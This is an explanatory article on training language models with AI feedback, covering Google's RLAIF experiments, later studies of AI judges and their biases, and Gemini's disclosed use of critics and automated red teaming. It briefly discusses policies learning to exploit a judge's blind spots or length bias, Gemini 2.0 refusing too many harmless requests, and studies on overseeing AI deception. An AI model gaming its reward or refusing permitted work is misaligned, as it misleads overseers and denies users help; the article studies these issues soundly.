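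### A labeler no larger than the policy

In the main comparison, the labeler, PaLM 2 Large, was far larger than the policy it helped to train. RLAIF may therefore have succeeded because the labeler passed some of its greater ability to a small model, much as a teacher model does in distillation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a similar objection from later critics, that many of RLAIF's gains may come from using a much stronger judge.

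The researchers addressed part of this concern by repeating the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler. Raters preferred the resulting policy, which they called same-size RLAIF, to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 Large supplied the labels. After the researchers corrected for length, both win rates were 59%.

This is surprising for a labeler that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. One reason may be that the reward model was more accurate than its labels. It picked the summary that people preferred 66.4% of the time, even though its test was not limited to pairs where annotators had been highly confident. Some random errors in the labels would have cancelled out. The averaging step would also have helped by giving labels close to 50% to many pairs where position had a strong effect.

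Lee and colleagues do not consider this a strict case of self-improvement. The labeler and the policy were the same size, but they were different models. The labeler had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy had been trained to imitate Reddit summaries, so the labels could have reflected knowledge of good summaries that the policy lacked. The summaries the labeler judged also came from models OpenAI had trained, not from the policy. The experiment does show that RLAIF can work without a larger labeler, at least for short summaries.

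Every policy in the study was a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which had a lot of room to improve, so the results may not hold for a larger policy. A labeler that can reliably spot a missing detail in a small model's summary might be much less useful for choosing between two good answers from a model as capable as itself.

### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF uses direct scoring, so it needs no reward model. Each time the policy writes a summary, the labeler receives it with the original post and rates it from 1 ("awful") to 10 (perfect).

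The researchers did not simply take the number that the labeler was most likely to output. They calculated the probability of every score from 1 to 10 and took the weighted average

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

Suppose the labeler gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2. Then

s = 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 7.7.

The researchers then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is

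2 × (7.7 − 1) / 9 − 1 ≈ 0.49.

With the weighted average, even small improvements raise the policy's reward. If a better summary changed the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely score would still be 7, but the average would rise to 7.9.

The team tested this on summaries with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler, because running PaLM 2 Large on every new summary would have taken a lot of compute.

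| Method | Labeler | Preferred to SFT | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLAIF | PaLM 2 Large | 71% | 59% |
| Same-size RLAIF | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 74% | 65% |

Raters also preferred direct RLAIF to same-size RLAIF in 60% of side-by-side comparisons. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, compared with 63% for standard RLAIF, according to the conference slides.

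Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because the policy was trained on the labeler's own scores, rather than those of a reward model that only approximates the labeler. At least two other explanations are plausible. The labeler scored the policy's own summaries as they changed during training, while the reward model had been trained on summaries by other models. Direct scoring also shows the labeler one summary at a time, so it can't favour the first or second. This could be a large advantage for a labeler that chose the same position 56% of the time. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and the advantage of direct RLAIF might shrink with a labeler that has less position bias.

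Scoring one response at a time does not remove every effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares how judges using a rubric rank responses when the rubric's items are in a fixed order and when the rankings come from a balanced mix of orders. Even for the judge with the least overall bias, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the top-ranked response changed for 21–38% of prompts. The Google study's prompt had only a scale from 1 to 10 and no such rubric, so it is unclear how much this problem affected the study.

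Direct RLAIF also takes more compute during training whenever the labeler is larger than the reward model it replaces. The labeler has to score every response that the policy writes, possibly over several passes through the data, while in standard RLAIF it labels each pair of responses once.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a later development of this approach, in which a language model judge reasons about a response before giving the reward. The paper calls this method a special case of RLAIF. The judge can score one response, compare two or rank a list, with or without a correct answer for reference. The developers first train the judge with reinforcement learning, whereas the Google team used an ordinary instruction-following model.

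### What a label cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human one about $0.67. They used OpenAI's published prices for GPT-4 for the AI label, although PaLM 2 had done the labelling. An average prompt had 830 tokens and an average rationale 61, and each pair needed both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057.

Google's researchers estimated the cost of a human label from the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries had 304 words on average, so each label would cost 304 / 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

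The AI figure is probably a little low. The calculation counts the prompt once for each order, but a labeler that reasons first must process it twice, once to write the rationale and again to choose. Counting both at the same prices gives about $0.11, which would make the AI label about six times cheaper instead of eleven. Lee and colleagues note that neither estimate includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the labeler. The estimates also leave out the human labels used to choose the prompts.

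Despite the savings, Lee and colleagues thought human experts trained to judge responses by strict policies should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment. An AI labeler's biases can pass into its labels, and reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

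## Have later studies confirmed that AI labels can replace human ones?

In February 2024, five months after Google's researchers first posted their comparison, Sharma, Keh and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute questioned whether labelling was the best use of a strong model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, they had the strong model write answers for a weaker one to imitate. This worked at least as well as having it label preference pairs.

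### Imitating the labeler

Developers of open models at the time often began with supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. The models improved in the second stage, and the improvement was credited to AI feedback. But GPT-4 had played no part in the first stage, so the improvement might have come from using a stronger model, whether for answers or for labels.

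To find out, Sharma and colleagues took questions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained open models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, in three ways:

- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the questions.
- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the questions, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
- The model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the questions.

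For the preference stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response y the score

score(y) = β × log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

and adjusts the policy so that the differences between scores fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The scores then differ by 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14. The formula gives the preferred response only a 53% chance of winning, so training keeps pushing the two apart.

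GPT-4 evaluated the finished models by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of an older version of GPT-3. Learning from GPT-4's preferences after imitating GPT-3.5 could raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitation alone. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

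They illustrated a likely reason with a simulation in which a student chooses among 100 actions that vary in quality. The student's choices start around the 40th percentile, and a teacher's are around the 80th. One version of the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, all labelled by their true quality. The imitator earned a higher average reward because the student's own choices included too few good ones to reinforce, a limitation that perfect human labels would not have removed.

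The benefit of AI feedback also depended on the model being trained. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own responses, and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the data made little difference, which suggests that Llama's lower win rates came from the model itself.

Sharma and colleagues thought their evaluation gave AI feedback an advantage, because GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the final judgements. It may also have given imitation an advantage, since AI judges tend to prefer their own answers and a model that has imitated GPT-4 will sound like it. The experiment with Claude has the same problem, because Claude was both teacher and judge. Human raters could have shown how much this affected the results.

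The study did not compare AI labels with human ones, and the researchers warn against extending its conclusion to RLHF. People find detailed answers hard to write, so their examples may be worse than the answers they prefer to read, which gives human feedback more room to help. Language models write good answers easily, and comparing two responses may take them more compute than writing one, because they have to read both first.

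This objection therefore concerns how much AI feedback improves a model, and is little evidence on whether human labels would be better. In Google's main comparison, the RLAIF and RLHF policies started from the same SFT model, so if weak fine-tuning examples exaggerated the gains, they did so for both.

### A labeler identical to the policy

Google's summarisation results are open to the objection. The baseline imitated summaries by Reddit users, and Google did not compare against a policy that imitated summaries by the labeler, PaLM 2 Large. In the same-size experiment, the labeler was no larger than the policy but had general instruction training that the policy lacked, so a policy that imitated this smaller labeler's summaries might have done just as well.

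The helpful dialogue task offers better evidence. Lee and colleagues used direct RLAIF with a labeler identical to the policy at the start of training, and raters preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. Imitating the labeler's answers could hardly have produced this gain, because the policy already wrote such answers, so the labeler's judgments must have added something.

This is one result, for one task and a small model, but it fits the simulation, in which feedback can help if the policy already produces some good responses. A developer who has a stronger model to copy, and a licence that allows it, may not need AI feedback. A laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger one to copy, so the same-model result is more relevant to it.

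### Labelling during training

In standard RLAIF, the labeler judges a fixed set of response pairs before reinforcement learning starts. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues moved the labeling into training. Two of them, Thomas Mesnard and Johan Ferret, had also worked on Google's comparison of RLAIF and RLHF.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the procedure. At each step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and the labeler picks the better one. DPO or a similar method then updates the policy, which generates the next pair, so the labels always apply to responses the policy is likely to give now.

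In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that this method outperformed both RLHF and methods that used pairs collected in advance. They could also steer the feedback by changing the labeler's instructions, much as Anthropic had done by editing its constitution.

AI labels have a practical advantage here because having people judge every new pair during training would be extremely expensive. RLHF therefore usually relies on older comparisons. An AI label on a current response may be more useful than a more accurate human label on a response the policy would no longer write. But the labels differed in both timing and source, so the result doesn't show which would be better if both were equally recent.

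*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the AI labeler's choices between two responses with scores for individual responses. The scores consistently agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did. The paper's method, which uses the scores to weight examples for supervised fine-tuning, also outperformed both online AI feedback and an online form of RLHF. These results support Google's earlier finding in favour of direct scoring, but GPT-4-Turbo did part of the evaluation, so the support is weaker than if humans had done all of it.

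### A judge trained on human judgements

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), another group at Google, tried to build a better judge. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2 on 5.3 million human judgements from public datasets, covering 102 tasks, and called the resulting family of judges FLAMe.

Each training example contained written instructions, the text to judge and the human verdict. One example pairs a news story about a council selling a Henry Moore sculpture with a summary that describes a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth". The correct verdict is that the story doesn't support the summary, because it never mentions a plinth. Sparrow's rule reward model learned in much the same way, from written rules and human verdicts, but only for 23 rules.

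On RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better response, FLAMe scored 86.0%. Brief further training on four sets of human preferences raised this to 87.8%, compared with 85.9% for a GPT-4 model from January 2024 and 84.7% for GPT-4o. On a separate test of bias, FLAMe was less affected than popular general-purpose judges by the order of responses, their length and irrelevant text.

FLAMe could save a developer from collecting new labels for each project, but it depends on human labels that others have already collected. These include the OpenAI summary comparisons and Anthropic dialogue preferences that Google had used to test RLAIF. Vu and colleagues excluded labels written by models, citing possible errors and legal restrictions. They tested FLAMe as an evaluator and as a way to choose among computer programs, but not as a source of reward for training a policy.

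### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied which cases an AI should judge and which should go to a person. They tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Careful human raters had already decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the team treated their verdicts as correct.

The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

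The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting 60.5% right against 71.3% for the human majority. Having people label only these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The gain is small because these sentences make up only 15% of the set, and people were about 11 points more accurate on them. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from those that worked best on the same sentences.

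The team then tried showing people different parts of the AI's work. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict often followed the verdict when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations worked better. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. A majority vote among people who saw the evidence was 91.3% accurate on the whole set.

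Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because the raters with evidence worked later than those without it, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a still later round, individual raters without help had improved to 82.7% accuracy, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep checking which cases people should judge and what information to show them.

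### Do people catch what the AI misses?

Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, later led two broader studies outside Google. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and human raters on tasks including general knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks related to overseeing AI systems, such as recognising unsafe plans.

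| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% (Claude Sonnet) |
| Human vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Gain from choosing between them by a rule | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | −0.3 points (average over 260 set-ups) |

The last row compares the combination with whichever source was better alone. In the safety study, the human vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. The rules the researchers tried achieved very little of this gain, mostly because they relied on confidence, and a model can be confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty, as GPT-5-mini's reported confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

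These accuracy figures do not represent ordinary labelling, because Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. Their tasks also have correct answers, whereas a preference label often reflects taste. The results still provide some evidence against replacing human judges with a second AI. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with the human raters' errors. On held-out items, taking the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have produced 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78–79% for one model paired with people.

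That advantage shrank when people saw the AI's suggestions. In one condition, raters received up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the human vote was right 36.7% of the time without suggestions and 20.6% with them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better where Sonnet was right. The study compared conditions without establishing cause and effect, but it suggests that annotators asked to approve AI labels may repeat the AI's mistakes, and the developer would then count those labels as human.

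Human judgement also helped more on some subjects than others. People corrected relatively many of the AI's errors about deception, while the AI corrected relatively many human errors about bias and fairness. In the earlier study, people did better than GPT-5-mini on only one dataset, a 60-item deception test, where they scored 83.3% to its 81.7%, a difference of one answer.

### Correcting biased labels

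These mistakes matter more if they follow a pattern. *ABC-Align* (2026), a study of training with few human labels, points out that errors in AI labels are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't average them away. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Rubrics give an AI judge more specific questions but don't remove its biases, since even the order of a rubric's items can change which response the judge ranks first.

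Liu, Shi and Sun explain that reinforcement learning can make such biases worse, because the policy learns to write the kinds of response that the reward overrates. A labeler that slightly favours long answers could therefore produce a policy that pads every answer. Human labels carry a similar risk, since Google's RLHF summaries grew longer by about as much as its RLAIF summaries.

A small set of human labels can reveal a bias and help correct it. Suppose a labeler picks the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People then judge 500 of those pairs and pick the longer response in 55%, while the labeler picks it in 70% of the same 500. The developer can subtract the 15-point difference from the labeler's overall figure. Xia and colleagues apply this idea to DPO's training loss, which measures how badly the policy fits the labels:

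corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels),

where the part in brackets uses only pairs with both kinds of label. If people and the labeler agree on all of those pairs, the correction is zero. The full method also gives some pairs more weight if the human-labelled responses came from a different model.

This may explain why mixing human and AI labels didn't help in Google's experiment. Adding human labels to a biased set dilutes the bias, while the correction is meant to measure and remove it.

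To test the method, the researchers took human preference data, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI labeler, and restored the human labels for 20% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses.

| Training | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| DPO on the uncorrected mixture | 65.0% | 55.3% |
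| DPO with the correction | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on all the human labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but the test was easier than real labelling because the errors were random. Flipping labels at random doesn't create a preference for long or short answers, so it doesn't reproduce the biases that the researchers cite. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with human labels, so the table can't show how much the AI labels contributed.

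Xia and colleagues ran another test with a real AI labeler, Qwen3-1.7B, and used a larger Qwen model in place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, almost exactly as often as PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on summaries. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% for labels from the larger model alone. The labeling errors in this test were more realistic, but no person labeled anything, and the larger Qwen model also judged the results.

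*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a similar limitation. In one of its experiments, which aims to reduce the number of expert judgements needed, the expert is Claude Opus 4.5 rather than a human. Its written comments guide a cheaper model as it grades plans for AI alignment research. The method might work with human specialists, but their comments would be slower and could be less consistent.

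*ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction of its labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. A developer could still train on the uncorrected labels, as Google did with its same-model labeler, but would have to accept whatever bias they contain.

### Where human labels still matter

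AI labels appear good enough to replace most human ones for short summaries and ordinary helpful dialogue. Human raters supported this conclusion in Google's original comparison and again in the work on online feedback. But the original comparison used a very small policy, and none of these later studies repeated it with a large current model. AI labels also reduce harmful responses, but it remains unclear how much of their advantage over human labels came from the trained models refusing more often.

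In fact-checking, human labels still help when the AI is unsure. On the remaining cases, ordinary crowdworkers are less accurate than the AI, so a developer would do better to spend its labelling budget on a few difficult sentences than on a sample of all sentences. People also catch some deception and unsafe behaviour that AI judges miss. Until developers can predict where AI judges will miss these problems, they need independent human judgements on some cases where the AI is confident. The fact-checking and safety studies measured how accurate the judgements were but did not train a model on them, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

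Mathematics and programming tasks often need neither human nor AI labels, because a program can check the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that such checks usually cover only a narrow part of quality and leave out matters such as tone and safety.

Researchers have largely not tested whether AI labels can replace human ones in medicine and law. Some have used GPT-4o's verdicts on medical answers as a reward, but a fair test would require training one policy on those verdicts and another on doctors' labels, then having other doctors compare the results. Questions of value are even harder to test because they may have no correct answer. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the more accurate judges of their own preferences. An AI labeler can predict those preferences, perhaps very well, but developers would have to keep asking people to know whether it was right.

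## What do the Gemini reports disclose about AI-judged preference data?

Google's experiments with AI labels used small research models, so they do not show how the company trains the Gemini models it offers to the public. The main evidence on that is what Google has published about Gemini: technical reports, shorter model cards, answers to a Stanford survey and a summary required by European law. Models have revised and selected fine-tuning examples since the first Gemini generation, and by 2025 a model also supplied part of the reward in safety training. Google's accounts of how it trained Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro do not mention a model labelling preference pairs or quantify any use of AI feedback.

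### Gemini 1.0 and the two versions of its report

In the first version of the Gemini report, from December 2023, Google described its use of AI feedback in a few sentences about reducing harmful text. The developers listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and medical advice, and gathered requests likely to provoke them. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the requests, and language models wrote others from keywords. The developers then examined Gemini's answers and created better ones for the kinds of request it handled badly.

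They wrote that they "heavily rely" on a recipe "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI" to create these answers at scale. They inserted variants of Google's content policy as "constitutions" and had a language model revise responses and "choose between multiple response candidates".

Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a week. A model might write three answers, revise each to follow the policy on dangerous advice, and pick the best. The developers would add the request and the chosen answer to the fine-tuning examples, and Gemini would learn to imitate that answer.

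When the model chooses one of the three answers, it also produces two preference pairs. Anthropic trained its reward model partly on AI comparisons, and Google could have used these pairs the same way, but it described the recipe only as a source of supervised fine-tuning data. This was AI feedback, because a model's judgement helped decide what Gemini imitated. The description does not establish RLAIF, because it does not connect the model's choices to a reward.

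Google trained a reward model for Gemini 1.0 with separate outputs for helpfulness, factuality and safety, which it combined in a weighted sum. The December version of the report does not make clear who labelled the reward model's training data. The developers wrote that they balanced this data with examples "where the model prefers to say" that it cannot help. They probably meant examples in which refusing was the better answer, although the literal meaning is that a model supplied those preferences.

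The April 2024 version of *Gemini* is clearer and has a longer account of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Google wrote that "human raters provide feedback" by comparing candidate responses or assessing single ones, and that the reward model learned from this feedback. For harmful requests, the developers added "safety-specific preference data". They did not specify who judged those pairs, but they discussed them under a heading about human feedback. One figure caption mentions "human-AI feedback", which could mean feedback from both people and models or feedback from people on a model's answers, but the text beside it describes only human raters.

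Google also changed its account of the constitutional recipe between the two versions:

- The words "heavily rely" are gone from the passage. The fine-tuning data now "includes human collections as well as" the recipe.
- Each type of harmful request has its own constitutions. For elections and other controversies, for example, Google encourages the model to stay neutral. Anthropic had instead drawn a principle at random.
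- The developers mention "more advanced chain-of-thought recipes", in which a model reasons from the safety policy. They wanted Gemini to cope with new kinds of harmful request without first needing many examples of each.
- A statement about the recipe's success is missing from the passage. In December, Google had written that in Gemini Pro it dealt with a majority of the harmful text cases the team had identified, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness.

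That last statement was weak evidence to begin with, because Google gave neither the number of cases nor a comparison with human-written answers. In the April version, Google offered an example instead. A user asks for a credible-looking website that claims the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard writes the page, while Gemini Pro objects and recommends scientific sources. The older Bard ran on PaLM 2, so the improvement could have come from the new model, the AI-revised examples, the human ones or reinforcement learning.

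Google may have relied less on the recipe by April, or it may just have described its data more fully. It described a very similar recipe in 2025, so it had not abandoned the method permanently.

### Gemini 2.5: a critic in the reward

Gemini 1.5 followed in 2024. Google later wrote that the post-training data for both Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 consisted of vetted instructions and responses, examples of tool use, and human preference data. That one-sentence description doesn't mention AI judgements, but the omission is weak evidence that Gemini 1.5 was trained without them, because the description also covers Gemini 2.5, whose training did involve them.

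The evidence is in the safety section of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google calls its method "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL*F, and the reward comes from two sources.

One is a Data Reward Model, an ordinary RLHF reward model trained on people's judgements of Gemini's responses. Google says it "amortizes" the human data, meaning that the company collects each judgement once and reuses what the reward model has learned from it throughout training.

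The other is the Critic, "a prompted model that grades responses according to pre-defined rubrics". This is a form of direct RLAIF. According to Google, critics don't need additional data, and developers can improve the rubric "offline". They could presumably try a new rubric on saved responses before using it in training.

Google does not disclose how it combines the two sources, although this determines how much influence the Critic has. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward is

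reward = (1 − w) × score from the Data Reward Model + w × grade from the Critic.

Suppose answer X appeals to people but lectures the user, so it gets 0.8 from the Data Reward Model and 0.3 from the Critic. Answer Y is plainer and follows the rubric, and gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average in which the Critic's score has weight w, X gets 0.8 − 0.5w and Y gets 0.6 + 0.3w, so Y wins only if w is above 0.25. At w = 0.1 the Critic would matter only when the human-trained scores were close, while at w = 0.4 it could outweigh a clear human preference. Google may instead combine the scores differently, or use critics for only some prompts.

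The safety section also omits the rubrics, but Google does list the policies behind its safety training, which forbid six kinds of content, including hate speech, harassment and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. For helpfulness, Google also wants Gemini to refuse only if no acceptable answer would meet the user's goal, and to do so respectfully, without assuming bad intent. A rubric based on these aims could penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers, unlike the ratings in Google's 2023 harmlessness experiment.

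Google again describes using the constitutional recipe in supervised fine-tuning. The developers now apply it both when Gemini breaks a policy and when it refuses a request it could have answered safely. People also revise some of the responses, but Google does not say what share.

The report contains no test of what the Critic contributed. On an automated measure of helpfulness and instruction following, Gemini 2.0 Flash did 13.2% worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 13.6% better. Google explains that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests and that it worked to correct this in 2.5. Google describes the same safety training for both generations, so the use of a critic probably doesn't explain the difference on its own. A better rubric, better fine-tuning data or better human labels might explain it.

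### Generative rewards and quality control

Google describes the Critic in a section about safety, and that description leaves unclear whether a model also judged essays, summaries or ordinary advice. The more general section on post-training mentions a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards", which suggests that AI judgement had a wider role. A program can calculate a verifiable reward, for instance by checking a mathematical answer. Google does not define "model-based generative rewards", but a generative reward model usually outputs its judgement as text, often after some reasoning, while a conventional one outputs a number directly.

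We can't tell what a judge learned from just because it gives its verdicts as text. Google's FLAMe judges did this too, but they had learned from human judgements. The Critic's grades are AI feedback in the full sense, since Google describes the Critic as a prompted model. It may be one of the generative rewards, though Google does not explicitly say so.

In the same section, Google writes that "a key focus has been leveraging the model itself" in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, for "more efficient and nuanced quality control". This could mean that Gemini removed duplicates, checked facts, flagged doubtful human labels or produced its own labels.

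Even using a model only to flag labels could change what a reward model learns. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs and pick the longer answer in 60. A model then flags 20 labels as probable mistakes, all from pairs where people picked the shorter answer, and the developers delete them. The longer answer is now preferred in 60 of 80 pairs, or 75%. The dataset could still accurately be called "human preference data" because people supplied every remaining label, but the model's flags have increased the apparent preference for long answers.

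Google's one-sentence description of the dataset mentions human preference data but no AI-labelled pairs. It also omits the Critic, which is unsurprising because the Critic's grades can be calculated during training and then discarded. Developers normally save labels on preference pairs, however, and later train a reward model on them, so a description of the data would be a natural place to mention AI labels. Their absence is modest evidence that they were not a major part of Gemini 2.5's preference data. The passage on the Data Reward Model is better evidence, because Google states there that people judged the responses.

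### Gemini as a judge of its own failures

Gemini models also judge Gemini's answers in automated red teaming. Prompted Gemini models act as attackers, searching for prompts that draw a harmful or unhelpful answer from the model under test. Other Gemini models, some prompted and some fine-tuned, score the results, and the attackers use these scores as a reward signal to improve their attacks. Google reports that the system can produce thousands of informative examples an hour for each area it tests, and that the developers use it to build evaluation and training sets.

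This goes further than Sparrow's use of Chinchilla, which wrote hostile questions but did not judge which ones had worked. Gemini's judges help select the failures that later training is meant to correct. They do not necessarily supply the correction, which could come from a person, the constitutional recipe or RL*F.

Policy experts provide some of the guidelines for these judgements, and Gemini drafts others, which people review before use. Google does not say who wrote the Critic's rubrics, but they could have been produced the same way.

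In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. The attackers were trying to make the models fail, so these rates would greatly overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The comparison between models also depends on the Gemini judges. If the Critic and the judges overlook the same kind of harm, Gemini could learn to produce it without its test results getting worse.

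Google's developers review the answers that its automated safety evaluations flag, and have found that most were false alarms or not serious. But this review can't catch harmful answers that the evaluations missed. Google's other tests might catch those, including a separate team's evaluations on data that the developers don't see, and examinations by outside experts.

### Gemini 3, Gemini 4 and Gemma 4

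Google's later Gemini documents contain less about training. A model card is meant as a simple overview, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. It lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures but does not define "critic". Google had defined the term only five months earlier, so the word probably still meant a prompted model with a rubric.

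The card also lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among the training data, separately from "human-preference data". Synthetic data could include answers for Gemini to imitate, prompts, practice problems or judgements, but Google DeepMind does not specify which. The card mentions neither constitutional AI nor generative rewards. This is weak evidence that Google DeepMind stopped using them, since the card describes almost no training method in detail.

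Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which covers a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, has a similar gap. It mentions human preference data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. A program can check some proofs, but a model or a person may need to assess other reasoning.

Google's separate safety reports on its most capable models have a different purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* concentrates on whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and who labelled the preference data has little bearing on that question.

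Statements about Gemini 3 also do not establish how Google trained Gemini 4 Argon, which has its own model card and safety report. Google DeepMind's index of *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training, starting on page 8, and about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One page is enough to name a training method but leaves little room for rubrics, reward weights or label counts.

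Google also makes Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Outsiders can run and study Gemma's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but cannot tell from them whether a person or a model supplied a particular training label. In its European summary for Gemma 4, Google describes the post-training data as instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. It uses the same words for Gemini 3 Pro. NVIDIA, which also hosts Gemma 4, lists the model's training labelling as "Undisclosed".

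Some indirect evidence suggests that Google trained Gemma 4 on text written by models. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes in its summary of the Gemma 4 report that Google filtered out "mistaken self-identification data", which probably means responses in which an assistant gives the wrong name or developer. A person writing an example answer would seldom make that mistake, but another company's chatbot would make it whenever it introduced itself. The filter suggests that some candidate training examples came from other models, but it is not evidence that a model judged them.

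### The disclosures side by side

In this table, "stated" means that Google describes the practice directly, and "implied" means that Google's wording makes the practice likely without confirming it. "Absent" means that the practice does not appear in the general sections on training and safety in the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports or, for Gemini 3 Pro, in the model card or the European summary.

| | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
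|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written or AI-chosen responses | Stated: a model revises answers and chooses among candidates | Stated: similar recipes, with some revision by people | Implied: "AI-generated synthetic data" of unspecified use |
| AI labels on preference pairs | Absent: human raters provide the feedback | Absent: people judge responses for the Data Reward Model | Absent: only "human-preference data" |
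| AI scores as reward | Absent | Stated: a prompted Critic grades responses | Implied: "critic feedback", without a definition |
| Written principles for the judging model | Stated: variants of Google's content policy | Stated: rubrics for the Critic | Implied: safety policies are listed, but no rubrics |
| Quantities | Absent: about 20 harm types, but no number of examples | Absent | Absent |

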